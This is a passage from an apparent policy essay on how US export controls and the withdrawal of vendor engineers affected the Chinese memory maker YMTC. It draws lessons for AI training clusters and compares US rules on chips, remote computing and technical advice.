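| 2026 | 267 layers in mass production | 47.0 (first quarter) | 33.4 (first quarter) |

YMTC's losses exceeded its revenue in 2023. Yet the memory chip it shipped after being blacklisted stored 19.8 gigabits per square millimetre, the highest density of any commercial chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Blacklisted YMTC Ships World-Leading 232-Layer 3D QLC NAND*.

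*YMTC's New Xtacking4.0*, an analysis by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, describes a next-generation design with only 160 working layers. The new chip held 12.66 gigabits per square millimetre, about 18% less than YMTC's 232-layer chip that also stored three bits per cell. TechInsights' *YMTC's Memory Developments Highlight China's Strong Position* suggests that YMTC chose a simpler chip because immature Chinese machines gave lower yields (the share of chips that work). Part of the evidence is a mark on the chip shaped like two mountain peaks, which might refer to a rumoured project, named after Mount Wudang, to replace foreign tools. TechInsights had no yield figures, so this explanation is an inference.

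YMTC then regained a leading position. In early 2025 its newest drive contained chips with 294 layers, about 270 of which stored data, and heise online's *YMTC* reported that the chips had the highest cell density on the market. By August 2026 YMTC was mass-producing 267-layer chips and developing ones with more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time*.

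Progress was much slower than before, though. YMTC went from 32 layers to 232 between 2018 and 2022, but only to 267 in the next four years. Some slowing was inevitable once YMTC had caught up and could no longer follow others. Adding layers is also only one way to fit more data on a chip. But TrendForce wrote in 2022 that foreign makers were already moving towards 300 layers, so YMTC probably lost time.

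YMTC's sales volume recovered well. NewMaxx (2026), in *YMTC rockets to 13% shipment share in NAND Flash*, relays estimates from the market research firm Counterpoint that YMTC had just over 10% of the world's NAND shipments in the first quarter of 2025 and 13% in the third. 이 (2026), in *中 YMTC, 낸드 출하량 2분기 연속 3위…매출은 5위 그쳐*, reports that Counterpoint put the share at 16% for the third quarter of 2026, which ranked third in the world, with shipments up about 50% in a year.

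Estimates of YMTC's share differ. In August Counterpoint put it at 14% for the second quarter. Its later report gives 16% for the third quarter but says the share had fallen since the second, so Counterpoint must have revised its earlier numbers. *China's premier memory-maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions*, in Tom's Hardware, gives an estimate below 5% for mid-2025 but doesn't say whether that is a share of shipments or of revenue. YMTC earns less per bit than its rivals because it sells mostly consumer products, and Counterpoint ranked it fifth by revenue in 2026 even when it ranked third by shipments.

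YMTC's profits in 2026 are a poor measure of its skill. TrendForce's *YMTC Eyes Record RMB 33B STAR Market IPO Fundraising* (2026) cites a 173% rise in YMTC's average NAND price between 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Revenue in that quarter was almost three times the quarterly average for 2025, so volume grew by only about 9%. Nearly all of the increase in revenue came from higher prices caused by a worldwide memory shortage.

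YMTC also had the money to keep going while it relearned. State-backed investors put in about $7 billion in early 2023, Pan reported that September in *Tech war*. From 2023 to March 2026, YMTC spent 96 billion yuan on factories, machines and other long-term assets, equal to 55% of its revenue over that period. A start-up that had already spent most of its capital, as Arcee had, could not have waited three years for results after losing its supplier.

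### Engineers, machines and parts

The US cut off engineers, new machines and spare parts at almost the same time, so we can't tell from YMTC's total output how much the loss of engineers mattered. S&P Global says Intel's NAND factory in Dalian received a one-year authorisation to carry on. Comparing YMTC with that factory wouldn't help much, because Intel kept all three. Some of the individual events are more informative.

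The second factory stood empty mainly because the machines never arrived for engineers to calibrate. If TechInsights is right, the 160-layer chip also reflects the quality of the replacement machines rather than the absence of American advisers.

The effects of losing parts and losing engineers are harder to separate. YMTC bought all the machines and spares it could in the weeks before the rules took effect, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*, but outsiders did not know whether its own staff could install them. Electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place during etching, wear out. YMTC had been getting chucks for its Lam machines from Lam, and in 2023 it was working with Chinese companies on substitutes. DIGITIMES reported that YMTC was also looking for non-American foreign maintenance firms. When the second factory did start up, it relied on modified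 older machines and on maintenance parts bought through intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC moves ahead with third fab in Wuhan despite US sanctions*.

YMTC shipped its record-density chip of 2023 without American engineers on site, presumably using machines they had already installed and a process developed before they left. The chip is the best sign of the expertise YMTC had kept, because it shows that the company's staff could run the existing lines well enough to make a leading product.

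TechInsights' assessment of September 2025 describes the clearest harm from losing the engineers. With no outside help to install, calibrate or maintain machines, YMTC had to use research engineers to adjust the ones in mass production, so each new process would take longer to reach full output. The research engineers got the work done, but they would otherwise have been developing the next generation. An AI laboratory would face the same trade-off if the researchers who judge its training runs had to spend their time finding faulty network cards.

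The rest of TechInsights' assessment was too pessimistic. The firm's vice president, Choi Jeong-dong, said YMTC could no longer expand its factories, but a year later YMTC's shipments had risen by about half, and its third factory was nearly ready to open.

### How the loss would affect an AI cluster

YMTC had been mass-producing for three years when its suppliers left. A newcomer on its second training run has far less experience of its own. The earlier illustration, in which the seller has done 63 runs and α is one third, can show how much timing matters. A first run without help again costs 100. Suppose the buyer loses all the benefit of the seller's experience when the seller leaves.

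| The buyer's run | Cost with the seller | Cost without the seller |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 36 | 80 |
| 8th | 34 | 51 |
| 64th | 24 | 26 |

Losing the seller more than doubles the cost of the second run but hardly affects the cost of the 64th. The table overstates the loss for a buyer whose staff learned from the seller. Its figures are also based on the seller being able to help with everything, but a withdrawal would take away almost nothing in the layers that vendors seldom sell, such as judging training dynamics.

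A customer that rents its cluster is in a weaker position than YMTC, which owned its machines and could stockpile spare parts. If the provider closes the account, the customer loses access to the chips. It may also lose the model if the checkpoints are on the provider's storage. The customer can protect against losing the model by regularly copying checkpoints and logs to storage it controls, which costs less than protecting against anything else on the list.

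An owner that lost vendor support could probably finish a training run already under way. With a good operator, a cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek-V3 would have about 107 failures during pretraining. If one failure in ten needed a part that only the vendor supplies, and each of these put a server out of use, the owner would lose about 11 of its 256 servers, which a modest stock of spares would cover. Over three years, it would lose around 215. Its technicians could take good parts from broken servers, much as YMTC's technicians modified its old machines, but the cluster would slowly shrink. Withdrawing support therefore comes too late to stop a thief who has a recipe and a working cluster, although it could make the thief's next model harder to train.

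Losing vendor support would hurt buyers of new hardware most. Arcee's B300s failed repeatedly until new firmware arrived, and a buyer who lost support in the first month would have been left with the early firmware. YMTC's experience fits this, since it had much more trouble with new machines and processes than with the lines it already understood.

AI software is easier to keep than factory support. A laboratory that has copied PyTorch and its own training code can keep using both after the vendor's staff leave, and can read the code when something breaks. A chip factory can copy less of what it relies on. An experienced AI team would therefore probably need less time to recover than YMTC's three difficult years, but a team that had bought its skill as a fully managed service probably would not.

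### What US rules cover

American export law developed around objects and documents that cross a border. Rented computing and advice fit it less well, and the US government has dealt with them piecemeal. It revises these measures often, so any may have changed since the dates given.

The October 2022 limits on US persons are the rules that most directly restrict engineers' help. Without a licence, US persons may not support the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China. For NAND memory the threshold is 128 layers, which is why the limits covered YMTC. In October 2023 the Commerce Department exempted individual Americans employed by companies based in the US or in most allied countries, though those companies still needed licences for controlled machines and parts. Because the limits concern chipmaking, they do not apply to an American who helps a Chinese laboratory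 run a training job on chips the laboratory owns.

The May 2025 guidance from Commerce explains when existing law may require a licence for AI training because the model is for a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It covers selling chips to a cloud company that will train the model, as well as US persons who perform "any contract, service, or employment" that assists the training. That wording would include an engineer who diagnoses a strange loss curve over a video call. The requirement applies only if the seller knows that the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence. "Knowledge" in these rules includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't safely ignore obvious signs. Ordinary commercial help, such as the help Nvidia says it gave DeepSeek, would still be legal unless such signs were present.

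In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to establish who their foreign customers are and keep records, much as banks do. The rule would cover most of what CoreWeave and AWS sell for training, because it includes managed services, in which the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. This reporting requirement drew on an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the identification requirement rests on an order from Trump's first term. Commerce had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

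Even a final rule would only reveal who the customers are, without forbidding them to train models. A rival could still rent through a front company, but it would have to give every provider a consistent story.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting Commerce require a licence for renting advanced chips over the internet. Renting a chip this way does not normally count as exporting it, so a Chinese company can lawfully use chips abroad that it could not buy. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate must also pass it, and it lapses if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill concerns access to hardware, so it would not apply to an engineer who only gives advice.

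Also in January 2026, Commerce began reviewing applications to sell China chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 on a case-by-case basis, instead of presuming refusal. Sellers must meet conditions on testing, supply to American customers and total volume, and buyers must have procedures to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. These conditions mainly concern where the chips go and who can use them, and they appear to leave Nvidia free to give an approved buyer ordinary technical support.

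| Measure | Step and date | Chips | Remote computing | Engineers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on US persons | In force since October 2022, eased in 2023 | No | No | Yes, for chip factories |
| Customer identification for cloud providers | Proposed January 2024 | No | Yes | Only as part of a managed service |
| Guidance on training models | Issued May 2025 | Yes, for weapons and military intelligence | Yes, for the same uses | Yes, for the same uses |
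| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, January 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Conditions on chip sales to China | Announced January 2026 | Yes | Yes, through the buyer | Apparently not |

Advice on AI training is therefore the least regulated of the three. An American engineer needs a licence to help YMTC improve a 232-layer memory chip, but generally doesn't need one to help a Chinese laboratory fix a failing training run, even though help with training may be scarcer.

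### Selling the whole system to allies

These rules restrict some buyers, but the American AI Exports Program encourages sales to others. President Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign customers, with chips, servers, networking and cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government selects packages and can back them with loans, guarantees and technical assistance. The sellers still have to comply with export controls.

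For an allied country with money and no experienced laboratory, such a package could supply the lower layers of skill quickly, because the companies that designed the parts would also make them work together. But the country might learn less from it than from buying the parts separately. Spain's first nuclear plant also came as a complete system, and Spanish engineers learned from it partly because they had organised themselves to learn. A government that wants its own operators would do well to write their training into the contract.

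YMTC's history gives such a customer another reason to ask. Its chairman, Chen Nanxiang, said in June 2023 that suppliers should "buy back" any tools they couldn't keep working. He was complaining about a US policy aimed at China, but buyers in any country can see that American engineers left within a week when the US changed its rules. The more often the US withdraws support, the more its allies will want to learn to manage without it, which would reduce the influence the programme is meant to create.

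### Whether to control support

One argument for controlling engineering support is that few people can provide it. KLA and Lam disrupted YMTC, one of China's leading chip companies, by withdrawing only dozens of staff. Support is also easier to control than chips, which can be smuggled and resold several times, because an engineer's employer knows which customers the engineer is helping and can end the work the same day.

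An engineer who leaves an American company and consults privately is much harder to track than one Lam sends to Wuhan, and advice given by video call leaves no customs record. Staff who aren't US persons can give such advice without breaking the American rules. ASML's memo applied only to its American employees, and YMTC looked for help from other foreign firms within a year.

The main objection is that a cut-off creates the competitors it is meant to hold back. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) reports that YMTC shifted orders to the Chinese toolmakers AMEC, Naura and Piotech, although it still depended on ASML and Lam for key machines. YMTC later planned a trial line with only Chinese machines. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions* thought the line could lift YMTC's share of the NAND market above 15% by the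 end of 2026. YMTC has since passed that figure, though probably not because of the trial line alone. More than half of the equipment in its third factory is Chinese. It plans up to 70% for the fourth, according to *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026). Advanced NAND still depends on foreign machines, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026).

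China had been trying to replace foreign chip technology since at least 2015. American policy later gave Chinese toolmakers a large customer with no better choice, and working with that customer gave them the practice they had lacked. Huawei's engineers gained similar practice from DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Ascend chips. If Chinese laboratories could no longer get help from Nvidia or foreign clouds, domestic companies would have more chances to learn this way.

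Sellers lose money as well. Applied Materials expected the October 2022 rules to cut one quarter's sales by about $400 million, or roughly 6%. Rhodium Group's *Freeze in Place Appendix* (2022) estimated that Lam would lose between $478 million and $1.7 billion, up to a tenth of its worldwide revenue. Both estimates include machines, so withdrawing support alone would cost sellers less. The AI boom kept revenue at record levels for a few years, which made the industry's warnings seem exaggerated, but the controls may have been starting to hurt by early 2025, according to Lim (2025) in *The U.S.'s chipmaking sector is ringing the alarm about Washington's chip war*.

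Controls on AI support would also leave untouched the free software and publications that Arcee relied on.

These objections are strong for repairs and cluster set-up, where sellers have a large business to lose and Chinese companies can already do much of the work on their own chips. A control there would probably slow Chinese companies' progress for a year or two, at considerable cost. The objections are weaker for advice on judging and rescuing a training run, because vendors hardly sell it yet and would lose little by refusing it to customers they can't identify. Such a rule would not stop DeepSeek, which has its own experts, but it could hinder a buyer who has a stolen recipe and nobody who can tell a healthy run from a failing one.
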